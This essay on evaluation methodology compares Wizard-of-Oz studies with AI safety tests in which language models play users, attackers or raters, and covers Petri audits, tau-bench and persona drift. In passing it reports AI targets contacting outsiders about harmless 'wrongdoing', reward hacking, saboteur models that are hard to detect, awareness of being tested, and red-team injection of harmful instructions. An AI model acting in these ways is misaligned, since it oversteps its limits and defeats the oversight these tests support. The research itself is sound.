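# What Wizard-of-Oz research implies for language models that play the human in AI safety tests

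## From people playing machines to models playing people

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person performs some or all functions of a machine that participants believe is automatic. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run such studies since the 1970s, often to learn how people would talk to a machine that nobody could yet build. The hidden operator is called the wizard, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

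Many safety tests of AI systems now reverse this arrangement. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, plays a person, and researchers study how another AI system treats that person. The model may play a customer with a problem, an attacker who wants something dangerous, or a rater who scores the finished conversation. A model in any of these roles is a simulator, and the AI system being tested is the target.

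*Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014), a review of four decades of Wizard-of-Oz studies, devotes a chapter to the method's limitations, including validity, reliability, time lag and the wizard's stress and fatigue. Some of these problems clearly arise because the wizard is human, but others may come with the role, whether a person or a model fills it.

### A session with Kelley's calendar

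In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) recalled coining the name around 1980, when he was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University under the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. The practice already existed. Researchers had spoken of an "experimenter in the loop", and Randy Ford, a colleague in the same laboratory, had studied a checkbook program this way. Kelley also used the wizard's interventions to develop the software until it could work without a wizard.

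Kelley's program, CAL (Calendar Access Language), let business people with no computer training keep track of their appointments by typing ordinary English. His 1984 paper, *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, describes the sessions in enough detail to reconstruct one.

Kelley's participants included a Jesuit priest, a symphony conductor and the manager of an auto repair shop. Each filled in a questionnaire and spent five minutes with Kelley learning the keyboard. Kelley then went into the next room, saying he would watch the printout and answer questions over an intercom. He didn't tell participants that every message between them and the program passed through his own workspace, or that a second terminal on his side copied each of their keystrokes.

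The participant now tried to enter at least ten real appointments from the next two weeks, in whatever words came naturally ("Meeting with boss next Thurs. 9am"). Kelley could read each message while the participant was still composing it, which gave him more time to respond. He let CAL's answer through if the program had handled the message, and otherwise supplied an answer or a new input himself. If a participant never tried to change an appointment, Kelley called on the intercom and said that a fictional Bob Jones wanted to move his three o'clock meeting. He kept such prompting to a minimum because he wanted to collect participants' own language and feared priming them with someone else's.

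Kelley interviewed the participants afterwards. None had seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even though the "computer output" he typed by hand contained occasional spelling mistakes.

Kelley handed the language processing over to software in stages. In the first run of sessions, CAL had no language processing and Kelley simulated all of it. He then wrote a crude language processor based on what those participants had typed. Fifteen more people used the program while he stepped in only where it failed. After each session he added the words and phrasings it had missed, and he reran difficult inputs from earlier sessions to make sure the additions had broken nothing. The first participant in this run contributed 55 new words to the dictionary and the second 22. After about ten sessions, most people contributed only one or two. Six further participants then used CAL without Kelley's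 help. It handled between 86 and 97 percent of their storage and retrieval requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts errors.

Kelley's performance figures come only from sessions without a wizard. His mistakes as the wizard may have shaped the program, but they could not raise or lower its final score.

Other studies kept the wizard in place to the end. Pettersson and Wik describe the "listening typewriter" that John Gould and colleagues reported in 1983. A hidden typist took dictation, and the system replaced every word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of X's. The aim was to see how much imperfection people would tolerate, so a human who just typed well would have ruined the experiment. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) describes a study in which 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory.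 The wizard sat in the same room with a laptop, posing as an observer. In studies like these, the wizard partly produces everything the participant reacts to, and any mistake the wizard makes enters the data. Automated safety tests resemble these studies more than they resemble Kelley's final six sessions.

### An audit with Petri

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how language models behave in invented situations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in October 2025, saying that researchers could no longer test by hand all the behaviours worth checking. It has since passed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

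An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short passage in plain English describing what to investigate. Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds. One is labelled "manic_episode_sycophancy" (sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear). A researcher gives the seed to the auditor, a simulator that invents and runs the test scenario. The auditor uses the seed to make up a user, draft the system prompt (the standing instructions that a target receives before a conversation starts) and write the user's first message.

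After each reply from the target, the auditor writes the user's next message, for up to 30 turns by default. If the target uses a tool to search a company's email, the auditor also writes the search results, because the company and its email don't exist. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach. A wizard can't do this with a human participant, who would remember the first attempt.

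When the conversation ends, another language model, the judge, reads the transcript. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites specific messages to justify each score. Researchers then read the transcripts the judge marked as most worrying.

In its first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models. In one line of investigation, targets did routine jobs in fictional organisations, such as summarising documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files. Some targets tried to report their employer to outsiders, in some cases even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic thought the targets may have been following narrative patterns more than weighing harm. If that is right, the auditor's storytelling affects the results, because a scenario that reads like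 the start of a whistleblower story may lead the target to continue the story.

Developers publish results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier laboratories and outside evaluators increasingly rely on such tools before release. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

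Anthropic's cards also report a broader in-house audit with the same division of labour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the procedure, the audit uses 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model as the most aligned to date on this audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, opens its alignment summary with the audit's result, a slight regression from Opus 5. The card for Mythos 5.2 still included the audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that readers of that card could not tell how far the model's recognition of being tested had changed its behaviour.

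Besides the audit, Anthropic draws in the September card on monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training data and analyses of the model's internal workings. Anthropic also sometimes treats the use of simulated people as a limitation. The same card describes a test of whether the model, with its safeguards removed, could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated.

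Human readers are also still useful. When Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that were deliberate saboteurs, the automated auditor identified one on its own. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, which contained evidence the automated report had missed.

### The three human roles

The simulated user is the most familiar of the three. τ-bench, a benchmark that the software company Sierra published in 2024, uses the usual format. One language model receives a private brief saying who the customer is, what they bought or booked, and what they want done about it. The target plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and tools that look up and change records in a database. The two exchange messages until the customer has finished, and a program then compares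 the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The simulated customer does not score the target, but if it forgets a detail from its brief or asks for the wrong flight, the database ends up wrong and the target fails the task.

Red teaming means playing an attacker, someone who wants the target to misbehave. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) treats Petri as a way to automate it. In one of the paper's tests, the auditor posed as someone giving work to a coding agent and slipped harmful instructions in among harmless tasks. The roles of user and attacker overlap here, since Petri's auditor often plays an ordinary-looking user with an attacker's purpose.

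The simulated rater scores the conversation after it ends. Petri's judge does this in place of a person who would read every transcript with a scoring sheet. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the target suspected a test, then compared several set-ups of the judge with these labels. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched the labels better than Petri's default, which scores all dimensions at once.

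Set side by side, the old arrangement and the new one look like this:

| | Wizard-of-Oz study | Automated safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The machine, or part of it | A person: user, attacker or rater (often the tools and surroundings too) |
| Operator | A hidden human, the wizard | A language model, the simulator |
| Studied | The human participant | The AI system, the target |
| Deceived | The participant, who believes the machine is automatic | The target, if it takes the user or attacker for a real person |

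The rater fits the last row badly because it deceives nobody during the conversation. If its scores are wrong, they mislead the people who read the system card.

The two methods also differ in which side of the exchange is invented, which the table does not show. Kelley invented the machine's side and took great care not to influence the human side, so the words he collected were really those of priests and conductors. In an automated test, a model invents the human side, so researchers need to check whether a person would actually say those things. Wizard-of-Oz researchers could take this for granted because a person had said them.

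### Reliability and validity

Two ideas from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help to sort the possible failures. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated, whether with the same setup or with a different operator or model. Validity is the extent to which the measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it.

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable, because it gives the same reading each time the same weight is put on it. It can't show that its owner weighs 75 kilograms, but it can show that the owner has lost two kilograms since March, because the error cancels out. A scale whose readings vary by ten kilograms can show neither. Validity is therefore a property of the conclusion drawn from a measurement, not of the instrument. In the same way, an audit score may be valid for comparing two models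 but not for predicting how often either will misbehave in real use.

Both failures occur in tests with simulators. Slater and colleagues measured reward hacking, which in their set-up meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score on the 1-to-10 scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had access to records of the same target's performance on a related benchmark. Since only the auditor's material had changed, this is a reliability problem, and a large one if two laboratories brief their auditors differently and then compare scores.

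An airline test that Anthropic discussed when it released Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), shows how a reliable score can be invalid. A customer wants to change a basic economy booking, but the airline does not allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark's designers expected the model to refuse. Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way to make the change by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. A scoring rule that accepts only a refusal would mark this answer wrong every time, and anyone who concluded from the score that the model could not follow airline policy would be mistaken.

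When programs play every role in a test, the test is easy to repeat, so its reliability is easy to examine. Its validity is harder to examine. Kelley could ask his participants afterwards what they had believed, and he could test CAL without intervening himself. When an auditor model plays the user, removing the auditor also removes the user, and there is no participant to interview. Which of the checks that researchers developed for human wizards still work when no human plays the role?

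## When a role may be simulated at all

Some of those checks come before the first session. In the 1980s and 1990s, speech researchers wanted to know how people would talk to telephone timetable services that did not exist yet. A wizard could stand in for such a service only under certain conditions. Fraser and Gilbert (1991) reviewed the practice in *Simulating speech systems* and suggested a general method. Their conditions reappear in *Design by simulation*, a chapter of the 1997 EAGLES handbook, a European guide to building spoken-language systems.

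### Three conditions for a wizard

The wizard must be able to imitate the machine within human limits. Nobody can search a large database by hand while a caller waits, so an open-ended simulation of a system that will do this has little point. Baudoux and Gronier (2025), in *Leveraging the Wizard of Oz Method for Stimulating Design*, worked around human limits by dividing the work. They simulated an assistant that turned an architect's sketch into clean plans, a 3D model and inspirational pictures every five minutes. This took three wizards, each selected by a test and trained for one kind of output, plus a coordinator who helped read the sketch and sent out the results.

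The researchers must also specify beforehand how the machine will behave. According to the handbook, this specification should be more detailed than an engineer would normally need to build the system. For example, a speech recogniser gets some words wrong, and the wizard should ideally make the same kinds of error at the same rate. Descriptions of recognisers often gave an error rate but rarely the kinds of error.

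Finally, participants must keep believing they are dealing with a computer. Typed text makes this fairly easy, though the handbook suggests releasing the wizard's answer a line at a time to hide the speed of human typing. Speech needs a synthesiser or a disguised voice. The wizard must also use only knowledge that a computer would probably have.

Researchers often run the study to find out what the machine should do, so requiring a specification first looks circular. The handbook's solution is to work in rounds, as Kelley did. In the first round, the wizard behaves almost normally, and researchers use what participants say to limit what the wizard may understand or say in the next. The simulation and the specification should converge, and two or three rounds usually have to be enough.

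### What the wizard may understand, say and do

The handbook divides the wizard's part into variables. Recognition variables define what the wizard may understand, from sounds and words to implied meanings. Production variables define what the wizard may produce, including voice, sentence structure and formality. Dialogue-model variables cover how the wizard interprets a remark and chooses a response.

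Speech recognition is the hardest part to simulate, because people cannot easily stop themselves from understanding what they hear. If the planned recogniser will catch 95 percent of the words in its vocabulary, the wizard has to miss one known word in twenty at random, which the handbook calls almost impossible. A wizard who can type the caller's words fast enough can let software add the errors at the right rate.

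The handbook therefore adds an error margin. Researchers decide how often they will tolerate the wizard understanding something the machine should have missed. They inspect the dialogues afterwards and discard any that exceed the margin. A wizard error is any departure by the operator from the specified role, which in this case means being too competent.

All three kinds of variable apply to a language model that plays a person. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with phone-support tasks. One of the simulated callers is a 64-year-old retired librarian who doesn't understand terms like "VPN". The model playing her has plenty of information about VPNs, so it must fail to understand on purpose, as the wizard had to. Her wording is a production variable, and whether she gets flustered or asks again is part of the dialogue model. Researchers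 seldom publish such choices unprompted, which is one reason Laurel Riek, who works on human-robot interaction, later drew up reporting questions for Wizard-of-Oz studies.

### The case for simulating the human

Some researchers defended simulating the human well before chatbots. In *The Oz of Wizard* (2009), Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati complained that reviewers in robotics accepted a simulated robot but treated a simulated human as a weakness. Their example was a specialist in mechanical hands who wants to know how reliably a robot can shake hands. A proper test with people would need thousands of handshakes with hands of every size, and the robot might break bones. There may also be no adequate database of human hand movements.

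They described an interaction with a formula:

b = f(r, h, e)

Here b is the behaviour of the whole system, r is the robots, h the humans and e the environment. In a Wizard-of-Oz study the experimenter controls the robot, which leaves f(h, e), the human's behaviour in the environment. In the inverse, called Oz of Wizard, the experimenter controls the human side and studies f(r, e). Both simplifications assume that the environment affects robot and human independently. A cluttered room that slows the robot, and so annoys the person waiting for it, would violate that assumption.

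A Petri audit simulates more than Oz of Wizard does, because the auditor usually supplies both h and e, and only r is real.

Steinfeld and colleagues named six combinations, depending on what is real and what the researchers measure:

| Name | Machine | Human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | Simulated | Real and measured | A robot tells volunteers to throw expensive textbooks in the bin |
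| Oz of Wizard | Real | Simulated | Gesture-tracking software assumes rough body proportions and a limited set of movements |
| Oz with Wizard | Real and measured | Present but hardly measured | A household robot, demonstrated around visitors, fails at about 20 of 220 attempts to put a mug in the dishwasher |
| Wizard with Oz | Partly simulated or hardly measured | Real and measured | Twenty-four people try out compass displays for steering a simulated robot |
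| Wizard and Oz | Real | Real | Eleven teams compete with search-and-rescue robots on a purpose-built course |
| Wizard nor Oz | Simulated | Simulated | A computer model predicts how well a collision warning for cars would work |

"The Oz of Wizard" prefers Wizard and Oz and considers Wizard nor Oz the least desirable design. It accepts a simplified human model when precise models of the human are scarce or unavailable and either the risk to participants is high or using participants is logistically infeasible. It also accepts simplified models in early iterations, but advises publishing such results only to show that the robot deserves a better test. It advises researchers who cannot meet these conditions to add "more Oz", meaning a better human model or some real people.

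Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) argued in *On LLM Wizards* that Wizard of Oz and its inverse both use role-play to get past obstacles to an experiment. They planned their own study in stages, much as Steinfeld and colleagues advised. They first ran 131 conversations between GPT-4 wizards and GPT-4 stand-ins for the participants, looking for toxic or repetitive messages. They fixed the problems they found before letting real people talk to the wizards.

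### A distressed teenager and a refund customer

We can test these conditions on two roles that evaluators simulate today, a teenager in distress and a customer who wants a refund. These are about as different as such roles get.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, including its 106 starting scenarios. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran 960 conversations in which a model played one of six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl.

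The teenager easily meets Steinfeld and colleagues' conditions. An ethics board would be very unlikely to let researchers put a suicidal 14-year-old in front of an untested chatbot. Neither team had a precise, tested model of what such a teenager would type.

Simulating a customer who wants a refund is harder to justify. Asking for a refund harms nobody, and people can do it on request. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The remaining argument for simulation is logistical. Barres and colleagues ran 279 tasks four times with each of four models, nearly 4,500 conversations in total, at a cost of about $40 for one pass through the tasks. Recruiting people for all of these conversations, and again for every new model, would be impractical, but recruiting them for a sample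 would be feasible. The logistics therefore justify simulating most of the runs but still allow for some real customers.

Fraser and Gilbert require that the operator be capable of the role, which is harder to establish for the teenager. Four clinicians compared two candidate simulators for Mock and colleagues without knowing which was which. They rated the winner "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. This is thin evidence of fidelity, meaning how closely a simulator behaves like the people it stands for. The clinicians knew the conversations were simulated, and no adolescent checked the replies. Clinicians also know teenagers mainly from seeing them in practice, and a teenager may write differently to a chatbot at night.

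The refund customer is easier to check, because annotators can compare each message with the brief. Barres and colleagues did so and found simulator errors in 40 percent of retail conversations and 47 percent of airline ones. Errors made the task impossible to complete in 12 percent of retail conversations and 13 percent of airline ones. GPT-4.1, playing the agent, failed 26 percent of retail tasks. If the annotated sample of 50 retail conversations is typical, the simulated customer could account for almost half of those failures.

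An error margin would exclude such conversations. Mock and colleagues handled one part of the teenager's role differently. When the script required the teenager to withhold all or part of a fact, another model checked the message, and the simulator could retry up to three times. But the check compares the message with the script, and a message can follow the script without sounding like a real teenager.

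Keeping up the illusion now means making the test realistic, so that the target has difficulty telling it from real use. Communicating by typed text helps, as it did in 1997. The handbook's rule about restricting knowledge applies in reverse, to the model playing the human, because a simulated 14-year-old who describes her symptoms in clinical vocabulary shows the target that it is being tested.

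### A specification for a person

The analogy with Wizard-of-Oz studies is weakest on Fraser and Gilbert's demand for a detailed specification. The designers of a timetable service decide what it will do, so if their specification is wrong, they can change it or build the machine to fit. Researchers can't make teenagers fit a specification, so they have to find out what teenagers do by observing them.

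The handbook's solution to this circularity therefore fails when a model plays the human. Its rounds of simulation converge because each round brings in real participants, whose words improve the next specification. With a model in that role, each new round adds only more of the model's own text, so the specification may converge on the model's habits.

Steinfeld and colleagues anticipated something like this objection. They replied that assuming a simplified model of human behaviour is no riskier than assuming that one can predict future technology. They have a point, since engineers don't choose a recogniser's mistakes either, and a wizard in 1991 who imitated a future recogniser was guessing. But researchers can discover a wrong guess about technology when the machine arrives, whereas they may never discover a wrong guess about teenagers if they only test with simulated ones.

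Both teams started from observation. In Mock and colleagues' study, clinicians stated whether each scenario came from a single case, several cases, a common pattern in their practice or plausible invention. Liao and colleagues built their personas from a list of warning signs and a psychological-autopsy study, which reconstructs the lives of people who died by suicide. These sources are good on what puts someone at risk but contain much less about how that person would answer a chatbot that has just suggested calling a helpline.

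One can reply that a test rarely needs to simulate a whole person, and that a narrow role can be specified well enough. The best evidence for this is Barres and colleagues' phone-support tasks, in which the simulated caller has a mock phone with 30 functions. When the agent asks the caller to check the status bar, the simulator calls a function that reads the phone's actual state, so it doesn't have to invent an answer. The simulator made errors in 16 percent of these conversations, and errors that blocked the task in 6 percent, well below the figures for the retail and airline tasks.

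The same reply applies to parts of the teenager's role. When a chatbot refused a request, Mock and colleagues copied the conversation and continued it in separate versions. The teenager accepted the refusal in one, asked again in different words in another, and applied emotional pressure in a third. Some teenagers surely push back after a refusal, and a clinician can define what that involves. The finding that chatbots give in more often after pushback depends only on simulating that behavior, so the simulation doesn't have to capture adolescence as a whole.

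Narrowing the role has limits, even for the phone caller. Agents tended to do better with a patient office administrator than with the anxious librarian. When the simulator had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. The caller's manner affects the score even when the phone has the same fault, and specifying the fault doesn't determine how the caller behaves.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

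The amount of specification needed depends on the purpose of the test. In software engineering, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguished debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which measures how reliable the software is. Operational testing needs inputs drawn at random from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Debug testing usually does not use such a profile.

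When a test is meant to find a failure, the simulated person only has to do something that a real person might do. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on similar grounds in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, arguing that they can show what can happen, even if it rarely does. One transcript in which a chatbot helps a teenager hide self-harm is enough to show a problem if a reader finds the teenager's messages plausible. A formal error margin matters less here because the reader can reject an implausible transcript. Realism still matters because the model being tested may behave better than usual if it recognises the test, which would hide the failure.

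Estimating a rate requires much more. Suppose that users behave in several distinct ways. The overall failure rate is then

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

where each p is the share of conversations in which users behave in a certain way, and each f is the target's failure rate when they do. A simulation can estimate the f's, if its fidelity is good enough. The p's have to come from real people.

Mock and colleagues found that, without a system prompt about teenage users, pushback raised failures by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 points on mental health diagnosis. Nobody knows what share of teenagers push back, and that share can change a chatbot's overall failure rate considerably. A hypothetical chatbot might fail 30 percent of the time when teenagers accept its limits and 42 percent when they push back. Its overall rate would be about 31 percent if one teenager in ten pushed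 back and about 37 percent if six in ten did.

Liao and colleagues' headline failure rate of 43.3 percent is even less of a forecast. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so adding versions can raise the figure but never lower it. This way of counting is sensible when looking for weaknesses. They also ran ten conversations for every combination of platform, persona and stage of crisis. This suits comparisons between platforms, but it gives the elderly persona the same weight as the teenage boy, whatever their shares among real users.

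Measuring how often a target fails also requires a simulator that rarely makes errors. If the simulator ruins 12 percent of conversations and the target really fails in 1 percent, the score mostly reflects the simulator's errors. Discarding the ruined conversations helps only if they are otherwise like the rest. If the simulator goes wrong mainly in long, difficult conversations, discarding the ruined ones makes the target look better than it is.

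OpenAI has tried to avoid specifying the user altogether. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took existing conversations between people and an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the number of bad replies as a prediction, which they compared with real traffic after release. In a similar earlier design, a robot learned pronouns from recorded conversations between parents and children. Steinfeld and colleagues classed that design as Oz with Wizard.

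Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replays of recorded users predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst estimate for GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. On average across all 20 categories, the replays were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay as it was under the previous model.

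In terms of Steinfeld's formula, the largest errors came mostly from e, not h. Williams and colleagues calculated that if the technical environment, including its tools, had been reproduced perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The older users' messages were a good enough substitute for the new users' messages.

Unlike simulated people, recorded ones can't react. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, and early trials of longer exchanges did not noticeably improve their estimates. But when a teenager pushes back after a refusal, that reaction is what needs to be tested. The data also left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which someone with a painful secret might well prefer.

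Outside researchers, who have no access to such logs, can replay public conversations instead. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not turn up even in a million replays, so OpenAI still relies on red teaming and other adversarial tests for failures that rare.

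## Inconsistency and error in playing the role

A person who plays a simulated role usually has to play it many times. Suppose a wizard is running a pretend ticket machine, and the script tells her to confirm each booking before she asks for payment. If she pauses for two seconds before each confirmation in the morning and six in the afternoon, the difference is variation within one operator. If she is steady but the colleague who relieves her is always slower, the difference is variation between operators. A wizard error occurs if either of them skips the confirmation.

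Inconsistency and error can occur separately. The script doesn't specify pauses, so two wizards can both follow it and still seem to participants like noticeably different machines. A wizard who skips the confirmation in every session is consistent but wrong. Repeating sessions with her won't reveal the mistake, nor will adding a second wizard who has the same habit, so someone has to compare the transcripts with the script.

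### One wizard over many sessions

For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024, first published in 2015), Schlögl, Doherty and Luz interviewed 17 researchers and three designers of voice interfaces who had worked on Wizard-of-Oz studies. When asked about challenges, nine mentioned delays caused by the wizard's task, seven mentioned hiding the wizard, seven mentioned keeping the wizard's behaviour consistent, and only two mentioned simulating the machine's errors. One interviewee explained that when a wizard is inconsistent, it is hard to know "which version of the interface" a participant's feedback is about.

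The counts show only what interviewees thought to mention in a conversation of about half an hour or less, so the other 13 may also have had inconsistent wizards. Schlögl (2013) writes in his thesis, *Supporting Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, that wizard training often took less than 30 minutes and that only two interviewees reported extensive training.

*Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2013) measured one kind of inconsistency across three studies. Participants spoke to a supposed machine, which answered with text on a screen. The wizard often split an answer into several short messages and had to guess when the participant had finished reading one before sending the next.

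In the thesis, Schlögl divided each wait by the number of words in the message before it to get the seconds allowed per word. He then calculated the interquartile range for each session, which is the width of the middle half of the values. A range of zero means that the wizard was consistent, while a range of one second per word means that the time allowed for a ten-word message could easily differ by ten seconds within a session.

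| Study | Sessions | Waits measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-package adviser | 11 | 156 | Ranges between 0.5 and 2 seconds per word |
| Revised adviser, text output | 17 | 117 | Consistent in 5 sessions |
| Pronunciation trainer | 13 | 218 | Consistent only in the last 3 sessions |

In the revised adviser study, the same 17 participants also did a task in which the machine spoke its answers. The wizard was consistent in 13 of those sessions, and in the other four her timing varied by only half a second. She could hear when the recording ended, so she no longer had to guess. Schlögl therefore recommended giving wizards an audio or video channel by default, or at least a timer, unless the extra information might make the simulated machine seem too intelligent.

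Nobody had asked these wizards to keep their waits constant, so their uneven timing was variation, not error. One wizard noticed the problem herself and tried to solve it by reading each message slowly in her head before sending the next.

With practice, the wizard in the pronunciation study became consistent by the end, but the other two studies showed no significant improvement. Practice also changed what the wizards said. In the revised adviser study, the wizard gradually replaced full confirmation sentences with "OK", as people do in conversation. In the pronunciation study, the wizard's typed feedback grew longer from the seventh session on, and so did his response times. Participants rated the feedback 4 or 5 out of 5 throughout, but each had used only one version of the machine, so their questionnaires could not have shown that later participants were getting longer feedback.

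### A change of wizard

Each of these studies had a single wizard and its own task, so comparing them cannot show how much depends on who the wizard is. *Improving the Reliability and Validity of Wizard-of-Oz Methods* (Li, 2012) examined this source of inconsistency and three others: the wizard's guidelines, the control panel, and the wizard's interpretation of both and of what the participant is doing.

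Neither strict nor general guidelines made the wizards highly reliable. Li concluded that the choice between them should depend on how predictable the participants' behaviour is. This makes sense, since a strict rule is of little use when a participant does something its writer didn't foresee, and a general rule leaves each wizard to decide what to do. Li also found it hard to even out differences in wizards' expertise and experience, but giving wizards extra assistance and less discretion reduced these differences to a level he considered acceptable.

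Li's four sources have close counterparts when a model plays a person. The prompt replaces the guidelines, and the simulator's tools replace the control panel. The model still has to interpret the prompt and the conversation, and switching models corresponds to changing the operator.

### Simulators in long conversations

Language models' behavior can change a lot within a conversation, but they don't carry fatigue or habits from one session to the next, because each conversation starts from the same prompt.

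In an early example, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 play both the wizard and the participant in 131 conversations. As the conversations went on, the wizard's consecutive messages became more similar in meaning. Their average similarity score, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.53 in the first four turns to 0.59 in the next four and 0.66 in the rest. In one conversation the two models swapped roles, and the wizard, which was meant to promote electric cars, began saying it could not afford one.

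Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, reduced the repetition, but at the highest setting the messages became hard to read. The wizard repeated itself less with people than with another model. With 56 human participants, its repetition stayed roughly level, and in matched samples of 25 conversations, the average similarity was 0.48 with people and 0.57 with another model. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. But most automated safety tests put a model on each side, the arrangement that produced more repetition here.

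A simulator can also gradually stop playing its assigned person, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2024, that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues tested four much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in conversations of 28 messages. Every four messages, four models that had not seen the instructions for playing the student rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54.

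Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Leins and colleagues then tried several ways of correcting the student during the conversation:

| Intervention | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full persona repeated, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instruction about the particular symptoms that had changed, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

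In the last of these methods, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and wrote a short correction. This slowed the later decline by 87 percent, but no method stopped it.

Some of the decline may be natural, since a real student who has already told a friend about losing his homework may move on to another subject. The experiment had no human students for comparison. The four raters agreed closely, but they were the same four models that played the students, so they could all be wrong in the same way about what ADHD looks like in conversation. Still, a fall of almost three quarters is hard to explain by a change of subject alone.

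Drift of this size would matter in a safety test. Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot becomes less careful with a vulnerable user as a conversation goes on. If the simulated user gradually stops showing signs of vulnerability, the chatbot may reasonably become less careful, and the researchers will mistakenly record a failure. In the ADHD experiment the student wrote only 14 messages, while the auditor in a default Petri audit can write up to 30.

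Asking the simulator is not a good way to check whether it is still in character. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes a design in which, at three points in each of 3,952 conversations, the simulated student filled in a questionnaire about itself while three other models separately rated what it had just said. Summing up earlier work of this kind, Leins and colleagues write that models keep giving answers that fit the persona when asked directly, even as their behaviour in open conversation drifts away from it.

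### Counting a simulated customer's mistakes

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, examined 115 retail conversations in which GPT-4o played the agent and failed in 40. They attributed four failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's brief and the other 36 to the agent. The four were faults in the specification, since no operator can follow an ambiguous brief reliably.

Later audits also checked the customer's messages in successful conversations and found many more mistakes. *AURA* (2025) compared every customer message in 50 of τ-bench's airline conversations with the brief. The simulated customers contradicted their instructions, left out details, misinterpreted things or were too proactive. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation to produce the error rates given earlier. More recent benchmarks report much lower error rates, including *τ-Knowledge*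 (2026), a successor to τ-bench, and *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that have to ask a user for help.

| Audit | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *AURA*, airline | Any behaviour not in line with the brief | 22% of 50 conversations |
| Barres and colleagues, airline | Breaking the brief or the general guidelines, or an unnatural or inconsistent message | 47% of 100 conversations |
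| Barres and colleagues, airline, critical errors only | An error that prevents the agent from completing the task | 13% of 100 conversations |
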